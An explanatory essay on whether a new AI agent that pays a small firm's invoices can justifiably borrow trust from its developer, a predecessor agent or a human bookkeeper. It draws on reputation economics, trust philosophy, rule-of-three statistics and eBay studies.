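# Why a new AI agent cannot simply inherit a trusted reputation

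## What people rely on when they trust a stranger

A reputation is what others believe about a person or an organisation, based on what it has done and what people say about it. Much of commerce depends on reputations because buyers and sellers, or employers and staff, often start out as strangers. A buyer who cannot judge the goods in advance can ask how earlier buyers fared. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal someone gives it by using tools to take actions, such as making a payment, booking a flight or writing code. A new agent has no record of its own, but it usually comes from a company that has one, and it may replace an older agent or a human worker who has one too. Buyers may well count those records in the new agent's favour. Whether they should is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about how reputations work and whether they can be transferred.

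Suppose a small firm gets an offer from an AI agent it has never heard of. For $200 a month, the agent would pay the firm's supplier invoices, up to $10,000 a month. It would read each invoice, match it to an order, check the supplier's bank details and send the money. The price is low enough to be interesting, since $200 buys about eight hours of a bookkeeping clerk's time. The median American clerk earned $24.36 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The firm has to decide whether to give the agent access to its bank account.

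### What the agent consists of

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Singapore government authority IMDA wrote for companies that deploy agents, notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but agents usually have the same main parts. The central part is a language model, which interprets requests and plans the steps. Written instructions set the agent's role, for example "pay only against a purchase order". A memory holds the list of suppliers and their account numbers. Tools let the agent open the inbox and send a bank transfer, and connecting software carries messages between the model and the tools. The agent also has controls, such as a rule that a human must approve any payment above a set amount, and a log of what it did. The agent's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced),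 the instructions, the tools, the memory and the connecting software.

IMDA also separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to act. If the firm's bank enforces the $10,000 limit, it restricts the action-space and the agent cannot exceed the limit whatever the model produces, whereas a limit written only in the instructions holds only as long as the model follows them. IMDA advises companies to prefer controls like the bank's.

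The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator deploys and runs the agent and, in this example, collects the $200. The user is the party the agent acts for, here the firm. One company can be both developer and operator, and IMDA's list of parties is longer, with separate entries for suppliers of platforms and tools. Suppose the invoice agent's developer is a famous laboratory and its operator is a company that opened last spring.

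Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the number of parties involved undermines the comparison with human agents. The law of agency assumes one person who delegates and one who acts. Outsiders may bribe or persuade a human agent, but they cannot directly alter the agent's reasoning. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the company that built the software around it and the person who typed the request, and the user can neither see nor change most of what the others contributed.

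### What a human bookkeeper would bring

If a bookkeeper applied for the same job, the firm could rely on several things. Some indicate how the work is likely to go. Others give the bookkeeper a reason to behave well or let the firm recover its money afterwards, and a few do more than one of these.

The most obvious thing people rely on is a track record, the observed history of what someone has done. If a clerk has kept a builders' merchant's accounts in order every month for eleven years, that is good evidence of skill and fair evidence of honesty. The evidence of honesty is weaker because a clerk whose thefts nobody noticed would have the same record as one who never stole. A new AI agent has no such history. Its operator may have test results, but they don't show how the agent has handled other people's money over years of paid work.

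References also give the firm information it could not easily find out for itself, such as a former employer's opinion that the bookkeeper is careful. How far the firm can rely on a third party's word depends on what the third party stakes on it. Paterson (2022), in *Trusting on Another's Say-So*, distinguishes guaranteeing from vouching, which everyday speech treats as the same. To guarantee something is to assert that it is reliable and to promise compensation if it fails. To vouch for someone is to assert, from personal acquaintance, that the person deserves trust, and to accept a penalty of one's own if the person lets the listener down. A guarantee works like insurance, so it is useful only for losses that money can make good. A vouch pays the firm nothing, but the firm sees that someone who knows the bookkeeper is also taking a risk, and draws its own conclusion.

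According to Paterson, a manufacturer can guarantee a toaster but cannot vouch for it, because nobody knows a toaster the way one person knows another. A vouch also cannot pass down a chain of people who have only heard good reports. If the invoice agent is a product in this sense, the famous developer's praise is backed only by whatever embarrassment a failure would cause and the sum the developer has promised to pay, which in the usual case may well be nothing.

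A licence is permission to do a kind of work, and the issuer can withdraw it. Getting one usually requires an examination, which provides information about the holder, and the risk of losing it gives the holder an incentive to behave well. A certificate states that someone met a standard when they were examined, so it provides only information. Paterson treats the licence displayed in a taxi as a trusted authority vouching for the driver. This doesn't quite fit the requirement of personal acquaintance, since a licensing office hardly knows each driver. The agent is at less of a disadvantage here than one might expect, because some comparable human work doesn't require credentials. Accountants can become licensed Certified Public Accountants, which may improve their job prospects, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*. But bookkeepers usually need no certification,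 and a new clerk may learn the job by working alongside an experienced one.

A bond is money or property that someone pledges in advance and forfeits if they misbehave or fail. The pledge gives them an incentive to perform, and it also compensates the injured party if the forfeited money goes to that party. Sometimes a third party, called a surety, promises to pay if the party it backs defaults, and may then recover the money from that party. According to the Surety & Fidelity Association of America, the trade association for the companies that sell them, fidelity bonds began as three-party guarantees of an employee's honesty and have since become two-party insurance policies that protect the employer. A modern fidelity bond on a bookkeeper therefore compensates the firm without requiring the bookkeeper to pledge anything.

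The cover is also narrow. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Bonding Program* gives employers free fidelity bonds for the first six months when they hire people whose backgrounds make it hard to find work. These bonds cover dishonest acts such as theft and forgery. According to the U.S. Probation Office for the Western District of Texas' *Federal Bonding Program Overview*, they do not cover poor workmanship, and the usual sum is $5,000. That is half of what the invoice agent could send out in a month. If an agent pays $4,000 to a fraudster because the invoice looked right, it has made a mistake rather than acted dishonestly, so a bond of this kind would not cover the firm's loss.

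The last thing people rely on, which needs no paperwork, is that a bookkeeper expects to go on earning a living as a bookkeeper. The median clerk earned $50,670 a year in May 2025, so a theft of $10,000 would bring in about ten weeks' wages and put all later wages at risk. This gives the bookkeeper a reason to be honest, but the firm learns nothing from it about the bookkeeper's skill. AI agents have no assets or reputation of their own at stake, as Cheong and colleagues put it, though the companies behind them may.

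### What a party is like and what it will choose to do

Economists distinguish two kinds of doubt about a stranger, which helps explain why one basis for trust cannot always replace another. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) uses a chef as one example. Diners may not know whether the chef has talent, which is a fixed trait. Economists call this hidden information. Diners may also not know whether the chef bought fresh ingredients or cheap ones, which is a choice, or hidden action. Diners learn a little more about the chef's talent from each meal, but past meals are a much weaker guide to the ingredients unless the chef expects to lose customers by using cheap ones.

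The firm has the same two kinds of doubt about the invoice agent. The first is whether it can tell a forged invoice from a real one, which more evidence would help to answer. The second is whether the operator will, some months in, divert a payment to itself or start paying suppliers early if they give it a commission. Evidence of good conduct so far does less to settle this second doubt, because the operator can change its mind.

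A reputation has two roles. It gives others information they can use to predict how the holder will perform, and it gives the holder an incentive to perform well, because a good reputation is valuable and can be lost. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, thinks these mechanisms are different enough to deserve separate words. He uses "reputation" when people believe a party to be something and "trust" when they expect it to do something. Other economists call both "reputation".

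Cabral's simplest model shows how the incentive role works. A seller can spend *e*, which is less than 1, to make a product that works. Buyers pay 1 in advance and never buy again if the product fails. An honest seller therefore earns 1 − *e* in every period. If a dollar due next period is worth δ today, the honest seller's total earnings are worth (1 − *e*)/(1 − δ) today, whereas a cheat collects 1 only once. Honesty pays if (1 − *e*)/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ *e*. The seller must value future earnings enough to outweigh the money that cheating would save.

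The invoice offer does badly on this kind of test. Suppose the operator could steal one month's $10,000 and lose only this firm's business. Even if the service cost nothing to run, the fees would be worth $200/(1 − δ), which reaches $10,000 only when δ is at least 0.98. A 3 per cent chance each month that the firm cancels for an unrelated reason would alone reduce their value to about $6,700. The fees therefore don't make honesty more profitable than theft by themselves, but the risk that other customers would hear of the theft, or that a court could find the operator and make it pay, might.

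This arithmetic does not show whether the agent can spot a forged invoice. A large penalty might lead the operator to test the agent harder, but the firm could not infer the results from the penalty.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers make a different distinction, between trusting people and merely relying on them. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* describes the neighbours who used Immanuel Kant's regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Shoppers can likewise rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, whatever they think of the shopkeeper. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will. Trusting someone means accepting that they could do harm but not expecting them to. It also means trusting them with something valued, and they normally have some discretion in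 looking after it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry sets out objections to the good-will account. People seem to trust strangers without assuming that the strangers feel any good will towards them, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness by self-interest instead. In his view, a trustworthy person takes the other's interests into account because he or she wants the relationship to continue. The standard reply is that this describes reliability rather than trustworthiness, since an employer can treat his staff consistently well for a reason that would appal them if they knew it.

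By Baier's test, most of what the bookkeeper brings supports reliance, because a revocable licence or a salary worth keeping would restrain even someone who wished the firm ill. An AI agent still raises an issue beyond the reliability of a machine such as a toaster, because it has discretion. If a long-standing supplier writes to say that its bank details have changed, and the instructions do not cover the case, the agent must choose whether to pay, hold the payment or ask someone at the firm. The firm could take such decisions back by approving every payment, but then it would get little for its $200. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a 2025 Oxford symposium where speakers made the same point about agents in general. They said that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigid human checking often defeats the purpose.

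So the firm needs grounds to expect good decisions in cases that nobody listed beforehand, which is more than Kant's neighbours needed. The firm doesn't have to decide whether software is capable of good will. The people at the operator and the developer certainly are, and they can betray the firm in Baier's full sense.

### The question

Trust can be "warranted" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. A firm's trust can be justified without being well-grounded, since the firm may choose sensibly and still be unlucky. When it decides, the firm can hope to assess only whether its trust is justified.

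A firm may have good grounds to rely on one party for a certain task because of what that party has done. Then a new party appears that is related to the old one. It may have been trained by the famous laboratory, be the next version of an agent that paid invoices for years without trouble, or take over the job of a retired bookkeeper. The question is whether the firm's grounds for relying on the old party are also grounds for relying on the new one for the same task. The task matters because a reputation is always a reputation for something, as Bar-Isaac and Tadelis insist, so a laboratory with a good name for chatbots may have none for handling money.

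Whether people extend trust in this way is a question for psychologists, separate from whether they should. A firm may feel comfortable with the new agent because it recognises the laboratory's logo, yet have no good reason to trust it. Whether trust is justified may also differ between the two roles of a reputation. A copy of a well-tried agent might perform as well as the original even if its new operator has nothing to lose. A developer with a great deal to lose might still release a model whose behaviour nobody can yet predict.

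## What a track record proves and what its holder stands to lose

Suppose the invoice agent's operator shows the firm a list of 100 invoices that the agent has paid for other clients without a mistake. The list is encouraging, but a fairly careless agent could produce one like it. An agent that makes a mistake on one payment in 50, on average, still has about a 13 per cent chance of getting 100 in a row right.

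### How much a clean record proves

A clean record limits how high an agent's failure rate could plausibly be. If an agent fails at a rate *f*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *f* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians use as an upper 95 per cent bound on the failure rate. After 100 clean payments the bound is 3 per cent, and after 500 it is 0.6 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 cases to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations.

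The bound falls slowly. If the firm has 40 invoices a month, the agent needs more than a year to reach 500, and halving the bound again takes another year.

The rule of three applies only to perfect records. Many reputation scores use a method that can also account for failures, based on the Beta distribution, a curve showing how probable each possible success rate is. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, fix the curve's shape, and its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), serves as the score. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this method for scoring traders in electronic commerce. A common starting point is *a* = *b* = 1, which treats every success rate as equally likely. The score is then (successes + 1)/(cases + 2). A newcomer scores 50 per cent, one success raises that to 67 per cent, and 100 successes without a failure raise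 it to 99 per cent.

A single score can hide how long an agent's record is. Eight successes and no failures give a score of 90 per cent, and so do 89 successes and nine failures. The agent with the longer record probably does fail about one time in ten, while the other could be excellent or could fail three times in ten. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore describes an AI agent's reputation by its level, which is how favourable the evaluations are, and its maturity, which is how much evidence lies behind them. The paper's model assumes that customers give more business to an agent whose reputation has a higher level or greater maturity.

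The starting values matter most when the record is short or contains no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast dye for X-rays. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new dye had such a reaction, so the rule of three puts its risk at no more than 1.8 per cent, twelve times the risk of the old dye. Starting from *a* = *b* = 1 gives almost the same limit. But those values also imply that, before anyone had tried the new dye, there was an even chance that it would cause a serious reaction in more than half of all patients, which no doctor would have believed.

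Winkler and his co-authors then start from the more realistic belief that the new dye is probably about as safe as the old one and almost certainly no more than five times as dangerous. With the same 167 patients, the upper bound drops to 0.11 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the assumption that the two dyes are alike, for which the 167 patients are only weak evidence. A firm makes the same kind of assumption when it starts with a high opinion of the invoice agent because the laboratory's earlier models did well.

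An upper bound can also be the wrong number to use. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder came out at 1.8 per cent with the rule of three's cautious figure for false alarms, but 5.3 per cent with the best estimate of the false-alarm rate. If an agent with no false alarms on its record flagged a supplier as fraudulent, the firm could make the same mistake by assuming the worst about the agent's false-alarm rate, and would then be too quick to ignore the warning.

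### Where a clean record misleads

These calculations depend on assumptions that often fail in paid work. One is that the cases are independent. If 480 of the 500 invoices came from the same three suppliers, the agent has shown that it can deal with those three, and the bound of 0.6 per cent is far too low for a new supplier.

The past tasks also have to resemble the next one. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) accounts for this in a simulated labour market by keeping a separate Beta record for each agent on each kind of task. Agents can also improve their records by training and then taking a benchmark test, which measures their skill at one kind of task exactly. No real operator has a test that exact, so a firm should give benchmark results less weight than paid work of the same kind.

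The basic Beta model also assumes a fixed success rate, but people get tired and software gets updated. A common remedy is to give old cases less weight than recent ones. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) does this for language-model agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly. The language model counts the good and bad events in each round, and ordinary code calculates the score. Because old evidence fades, an agent can never build up more than the equivalent of ten good cases, and its score always stays between 1/12 and 11/12. The score can therefore respond quickly when an agent changes, but even a thousand clean rounds cannot raise it above 92 per cent.

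Finally, a track record includes only the failures that someone noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The correction is easy to calculate if one knows what share of failures is noticed. If clients notice only half of the wrong payments, the bound on the failure rate after 500 apparently clean payments is 1.2 per cent instead of 0.6. Clients usually learn of a payment to the wrong account when the real supplier asks for its money, but they may not learn of a duplicate payment, since the supplier has less reason to complain.

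Rare but large losses are the hardest to rule out. Suppose most of the firm's invoices are for about $100, but one in every 1,000 is a skilful forgery for $5,000, and the agent would pay every forgery it received. It would still have a 61 per cent chance of handling 500 invoices without meeting one. Even after that clean record, at 40 invoices a month the firm should expect to lose an average of $200 a month, as much as it pays for the service. To get the 95 per cent bound down to one in 1,000, the firm would need 3,000 clean payments, which would take more than six years. This also assumes that forgers keep working at the same rate and do not learn which agents are easy to fool. The firm would do better to test the agent by sending it some forged invoices.

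### When honesty pays

Even a long clean record is weaker evidence of what the operator will choose to do next month. To judge that, the firm needs to know what the operator would lose.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined how far the fear of losing customers can replace the courts. In their model, no contract is enforceable and managers care only about money. The model otherwise deliberately favours reputation, since every customer hears at once about any cheating, nobody forgets it, and a cheat cannot come back under a new name. Firms still cheat whenever competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, because a firm that makes no profit on its customers loses nothing when they leave. Customers foresee this and will pay only for the lowest quality, so firms supply nothing better.

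Klein and Leffler's solution is a higher price. If customers pay enough above cost, the profits on future sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating, so the firm stays honest to keep them. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Their argument also means that a very low price should worry a buyer who has no other protection.

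The condition for honesty can account for cheats who escape detection. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of being caught, and *L* the present value of the future income a provider loses if caught. An honest provider keeps *L*, while a cheat gains *g* and keeps *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so honesty pays when *L* is at least *g* + (1 − *p*)*L*, which simplifies to *g* ≤ *pL*.

Suppose the operator that could steal one month's $10,000 has an 80 per cent chance of being caught. Suppose too that it is an established provider that expects to keep the client for years, so it values a dollar due next month at 99 cents today. Its future fees of $200 a month are then worth $19,800, and its expected loss from stealing, *pL*, is about $15,800. That is more than the $10,000 it could steal, so it does better by staying honest, but fairly small changes in the assumptions would reverse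 this result.

| Assumptions | *L* | *pL* | Does honesty pay when *g* = $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established provider, no running costs, *p* = 0.8 | $19,800 | $15,800 | Yes |
| The same, but *p* = 0.5 | $19,800 | $9,900 | No, just |
| The same as the first row, but the service costs $100 a month to run | $9,900 | $7,900 | No |
| The same as the first row, but with a 3 per cent chance each month that the client leaves anyway | $4,800 | $3,900 | No |
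| The same as the row above, but being caught costs the operator three such clients | $14,500 | $11,600 | Yes |

Running costs matter because the operator loses only its profit when a client leaves, not the whole fee. The last row shows how much the operator's loss depends on clients talking to each other, which Klein and Leffler assumed they do. A new operator with one client and no certainty of surviving the year has much less to lose than any of these figures.

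The chance of being caught also varies with the kind of cheating. A stolen $10,000 is hard to hide, but if the operator takes commissions from suppliers for paying them early, the firm might have only a 5 per cent chance of finding out. Even in the first row's favourable case, *pL* would then be $990, so fear of losing the client would not deter the operator from taking $1,000 in commissions.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the extra price has to be. In his model, a firm can build a good name, then cut quality and keep charging the old price until customers notice. His earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), derives the price that removes the incentive to do this. If good work costs *c* per period, the worst acceptable work costs *c*₀, and the interest rate per period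 is *r*, the price must be *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

Suppose checking invoices carefully costs the operator $150 a month for each client, and paying every invoice unchecked costs $50. At an interest rate of 1 per cent a month, the price has to be $151 if clients notice careless work within a month, and about $163 if they take a year. The price is higher with a longer delay because the operator can charge the old price for careless work for more months. Shapiro shows that the same happens when clients often fail to detect the quality of the work.

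The same extra dollar repays a newcomer for the loss it takes while becoming known. In the version where clients notice within a month, a newcomer has to sell its first month of careful work for $50, the price of careless work, because clients have no reason yet to expect better. It loses $100 that month. Afterwards it earns $1 a month more than its costs, and at 1 per cent monthly interest, a dollar a month for ever is worth $100. If newcomers could charge the full price from the start, some would sell careless work for a month and leave.

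### Evidence from eBay

On the auction site eBay, strangers buy from one another and usually pay before the goods arrive. In the years the main studies cover, buyers could rate a seller positive, neutral or negative after each sale, and the site showed the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomised experiment with John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author of the paper. Swanson had an eBay score above 2,000 with a single negative rating, and he opened seven new accounts with no ratings. Over twelve weeks he listed matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his established name and the other to a new one. He gave all buyers the same service. In the 198 usable pairs, 63 per cent of the lots under the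 established name sold, against 56 per cent under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 per cent more to the established name, a little over a dollar on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from slightly below zero to almost 19 per cent.

Earlier studies had compared different sellers, so those with good scores might also have had better photographs or quicker replies. In this experiment, Swanson wrote all the listings. It is therefore fairly good evidence that buyers treat a record as information, although some of the difference may come from his old customers, who made up a larger share of the bidders under his own name. Buyers who trusted the new accounts less were mistaken, since they would have received Swanson's usual service, but they couldn't have known that.

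The experiment provides only indirect evidence about incentives. The 8.1 per cent premium gives some idea of what Swanson would lose with his good name, but he never varied his own conduct. The paper leaves open whether such a premium is large enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating, because it is unknown how much a dishonest seller could gain or how long he could go on cheating.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings, compared 35 more pairs of lots, and found no measurable effect. Buyers probably should have cared, because in eBay's transactions from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier complaint received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71 per cent of sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for sellers in the same range with one earlier complaint. The researchers' best guess is that most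 buyers looked only at the net score, which one complaint hardly changes, and never opened the page with the details. However, the sample was small, and the complaints were vague and came from accounts without any ratings of their own.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, did find a penalty when they followed eBay sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8 per cent after it. This is the best evidence here that *L* is real, because the seller loses business soon after a complaint. In an earlier version of their work, the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003, which may explain why Resnick and colleagues saw no such effect.

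Cabral and Hortacsu also found that later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first one and did much less damage. This fits the incentive argument, since a seller whose reputation has already suffered has less reason to take care over the next parcel. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site, as one would expect of people who no longer need their customers. But a seller who falls ill or runs short of money might also send parcels late, get complaints and then quit, without deciding to cheat. The study did not assign complaints at random, so it cannot fully separate the two explanations.

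### When almost every rating is good

Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers gave eBay sellers a negative rating only 1 per cent of the time. Most sellers may have been reliable, but the ratings may also have been inflated, meaning better than the sellers deserved. Only about half of buyers left a rating at all, so some dissatisfied customers may have kept quiet, and the researchers compare leaving a positive rating to saying thank you.

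Early ratings of AI agents also bunch towards the top, and they may not carry over from one platform to another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. On one of the three blockchains studied, most scores fall between 70 and 80. On another, many are exactly 100, with a second cluster near zero. Some ratings measure quality, while others measure response time or whether the agent could be reached at all. When the same agent was registered on more than one blockchain, its scores showed no significant correlation. Agents may do different work on different blockchains, which would explain part of this, but a firm could not safely use a score from one blockchain to predict the agent's rating on another, let alone how it would handle invoices.

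Ratings are less informative when dissatisfied clients stay silent. Suppose a careless operator gets 5 per cent of jobs wrong, a careful one gets 1 per cent wrong, and only one in five dissatisfied clients complains. If every other client leaves a positive rating, the careless operator has a 61 per cent chance of reaching 50 ratings without a complaint, and the careful one has a 90 per cent chance. A perfect score would hardly help the firm tell them apart. Ratings would also do little to keep either operator honest, because an operator whose dissatisfied clients stay silent can go on selling to everyone else.

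## When a good name can pass to a new holder

Because the invoice agent has so little record of its own, its operator may point to someone else's, such as the laboratory's or an earlier agent's. People often accept such substitutes. They keep going to a dental practice after the dentist retires, try a new product because they liked an old one from the same company, and hire law firms whose founders died long ago. Economists have found several reasons why this can be sensible, though each depends on assumptions that do not always hold.

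### Owners who can sell the name

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, asks how customers could trust a firm whose owners each stay only a short time. In his model, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If the buyer stays away, both get 0. If the buyer trusts an honest seller, each gets 1, but a seller who abuses the trust gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. In a single deal the seller does better by cheating, so the buyer stays away. The prospect of future business can keep a long-lived seller honest, but not one who retires after a single deal.

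Kreps's solution is to let the seller own something that outlasts the deal. Each new owner buys the firm's name for a price *p*, makes one deal under it and then sells it to the next owner for the same price. Buyers trust a name only if no owner has ever abused their trust under it, so a single abuse makes it worthless. An honest owner earns 1 from the deal and recovers *p* by selling the name, for a net gain of 1. An owner who cheats earns 2 but can't resell the name, so the net gain is 2 − *p*. Honesty is therefore more profitable if *p* is more than 1. If the name costs 1.50, for example, a cheat nets only 0.50.

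The name works rather like a bond that each owner posts on arrival and gets back on leaving. But when an owner cheats, the name loses value and nobody receives what was lost, so the cheated buyer gets no compensation.

The arrangement also depends heavily on expectations. An owner will pay for the name only if a later owner is likely to pay for it too. If buyers expect sellers to abuse their trust whatever name they use, names are worthless and sellers have no reason to be honest, so the buyers turn out to be right. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, regard this as a shortcoming of the model. The same problem arises if everyone knows who the last owner will be. That owner cannot resell the name and will cheat, so buyers will stay away. The previous owner then has nobody to sell the name to, and the same reasoning applies to every owner before that.

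Kreps's sellers all know how to do good work, so the model explains only why a new owner might be honest. Even honesty can be hard to judge in situations nobody planned for. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that Kreps used corporate culture to deal with this. A firm follows some general principle in unforeseen cases and teaches it to its staff, so that people can tell whether the firm has acted fairly. A new owner who buys the name without learning the principle may unintentionally break customers' trust.

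### When customers cannot see the sale

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, instead considers sellers who differ in ability. A firm's only asset is its name, and customers do not see when the name changes owners. A good name is worth buying because its new owner looks like the person who earned it. Names keep their value even if everyone knows when trading will end, so this market does not unravel as Kreps's does. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) shows that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

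Tadelis proved that no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard* (Filipovich, 2002) explains the two effects behind this result. Good sellers find it easier to maintain a reputation, which makes a good name more valuable to them, but they also find it easier to build one from nothing, so they have less need to buy one. If customers believed that only good sellers bought good names, they would blame failures on bad luck, and a name would survive a good deal of poor work. This would make good names very attractive to bad sellers, who could hardly earn such names themselves. Bad sellers would then start buying them, which would make the customers' belief false.

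Mailath and Samuelson (1998), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where competent firms choose how much effort to make. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they hope to improve. Inept newcomers buy either poor reputations or excellent ones, and they deplete the excellent ones. In such a market, a customer who discovers that an excellent name has changed hands has reason to be more careful.

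Economists disagree about whether a market for names makes sellers behave better overall. Owners normally have less reason to take care as retirement approaches, but in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis finds that the chance to sell the name gives old owners as strong an incentive as young ones. Filipovich is less optimistic, because a good name can fetch a price only if it distinguishes its holder from someone worse, and in his models this requires some young sellers to cheat. Their cheating cancels out the gains from old owners' better behaviour. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find a further drawback. When owners can sell their trademarks, they receive more of the reward for good work at the sale and less while they are working. If they would rather have income sooner, they all end up worse off.

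These results are all theoretical. *Names and Reputations*, an empirical study of residential plumbing firms, looked at firms that change their own names. A firm with a record of complaints one standard deviation above the mean was 133 per cent more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or close. This suggests that plumbers expect customers to judge them by past work done under the same name. The study doesn't test whether a good name helps customers predict a new owner's work. It does suggest that the names still in use make plumbers as a whole look better than they are, because some of the worst records disappeared with the old names.

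### When patients know that the doctor has changed

Hakenes and Peitz show that a reputation can pass to a new owner even when every customer notices the change. Their example is the sale of a German doctor's practice. Doctors receive higher fees for treating privately insured patients, so they want as many as they can get. Patients can tell after one treatment whether their doctor is good or bad, but they know nothing about other doctors. When a doctor retires, new doctors bid for the practice. The patients see who takes over but not what the new doctor paid.

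Suppose each practice has 1,000 patients, who come once a year. Half of all doctors are good, 30 per cent of patients have private insurance, and every year a fifth of patients move away and new ones replace them. Private patients leave bad doctors and stay with good ones. With these figures, Hakenes and Peitz's formulas give a share of private patients of 50 per cent in a good doctor's practice and 10 per cent in a bad doctor's. If a private patient brings in €100 a year more than another patient, the good practice earns €40,000 a year more than the bad one.

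Now a good doctor retires, and the patients assume that the next doctor will be good too. A bad successor would collect the extra €40,000 for only a year before the private patients left, so the good practice is worth €40,000 more to a bad doctor than one with a poor reputation would be. A good successor would keep the patients. A good doctor who instead bought the practice with the poor reputation would gain private patients only gradually, and would have 400 fewer than at the good practice in the first year, 320 fewer in the second and 256 fewer in the third. Over those three years alone, the good practice is worth €97,600 more to a good doctor, who can therefore outbid the bad one, so the patients' assumption is correct.

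The main difference from Tadelis's model is that the reputation exists only among the practice's own patients, who soon find out if the new doctor is bad. Hakenes and Peitz point out several ways in which the result could fail:

- If patients often fail to notice poor treatment, a bad successor keeps them for longer and can afford to bid more. Bad doctors may also earn more from each patient for a while, by ordering extra visits and tests.
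- If changing doctors is too much trouble, patients stay with bad doctors as well, and a good practice is no longer worth more to a good successor.
- If retiring doctors can easily falsify their books, bidders cannot tell which practices are good.
- If everyone in town knew the reputation of every practice, other expectations could also prove self-fulfilling, including the belief that bad doctors always take over good practices.

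In practice, an average of 30 per cent of privately insured patients switch doctors after a sale, according to a 1996 guidebook for German doctors by Klapp, cited by Hakenes and Peitz. Some of them may leave because they prefer an older doctor or a different manner, rather than because they doubt the new doctor's ability.

### One name on many products or many people

A company can also put its own good name on a new product, which economists call umbrella branding. In a 1988 article, Birger Wernerfelt argued that the old product works as a bond for the new one. The owner does not want to lose the old product's reputation, so customers can treat the owner's willingness to risk it as some evidence of the new product's quality.

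In Cabral's simple model of how this affects prices, a good seller's products always work. Suppose a bad seller's products work half the time, half of all sellers are good, and a working product is worth $1 to a buyer. Buyers would then pay 75 cents for a new product under an unknown name. If an established brand's record has convinced them that its owner is 80 per cent likely to be good, they would pay 90 cents for its new product. Bad sellers have more reason than good ones to keep an established brand off a new product, because a failure would lower the price of the old one. If buyers expect only half of the bad sellers to take that risk, they would pay 94 cents for a new product under the established brand.

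Cabral's model assumes that a seller who is good at one thing is good at everything. This may be reasonable for a company that moves from jam to marmalade, but much less so for one that moves from jam to car tyres. The incentive to stay honest can also be weaker than it looks, because a company with two products can cheat on both at once. The old product protects customers of the new one only if it earns more than is needed to keep the company honest about the old one. The economist Eric Rasmusen concludes that only a firm with a monopoly on at least one product can extend its reputation to other products in this way.

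A group can also share a name. Jean Tirole's 1996 article *A Theory of Collective Reputations* starts from the fact that outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge members by what the group has done. This helps a newcomer to a respected firm, but if the older members were corrupt, outsiders distrust the new ones, who then have less to gain from being honest. The bad reputation can continue long after the people who caused it have left.

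Sharing a name can also keep members working hard. In some of Cabral's models, sellers stop trying once customers are certain what those sellers are like. Neeman, Oery and Yu argue in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* that a shared name makes customers less likely to form extreme beliefs about a firm after a very good or very bad run.

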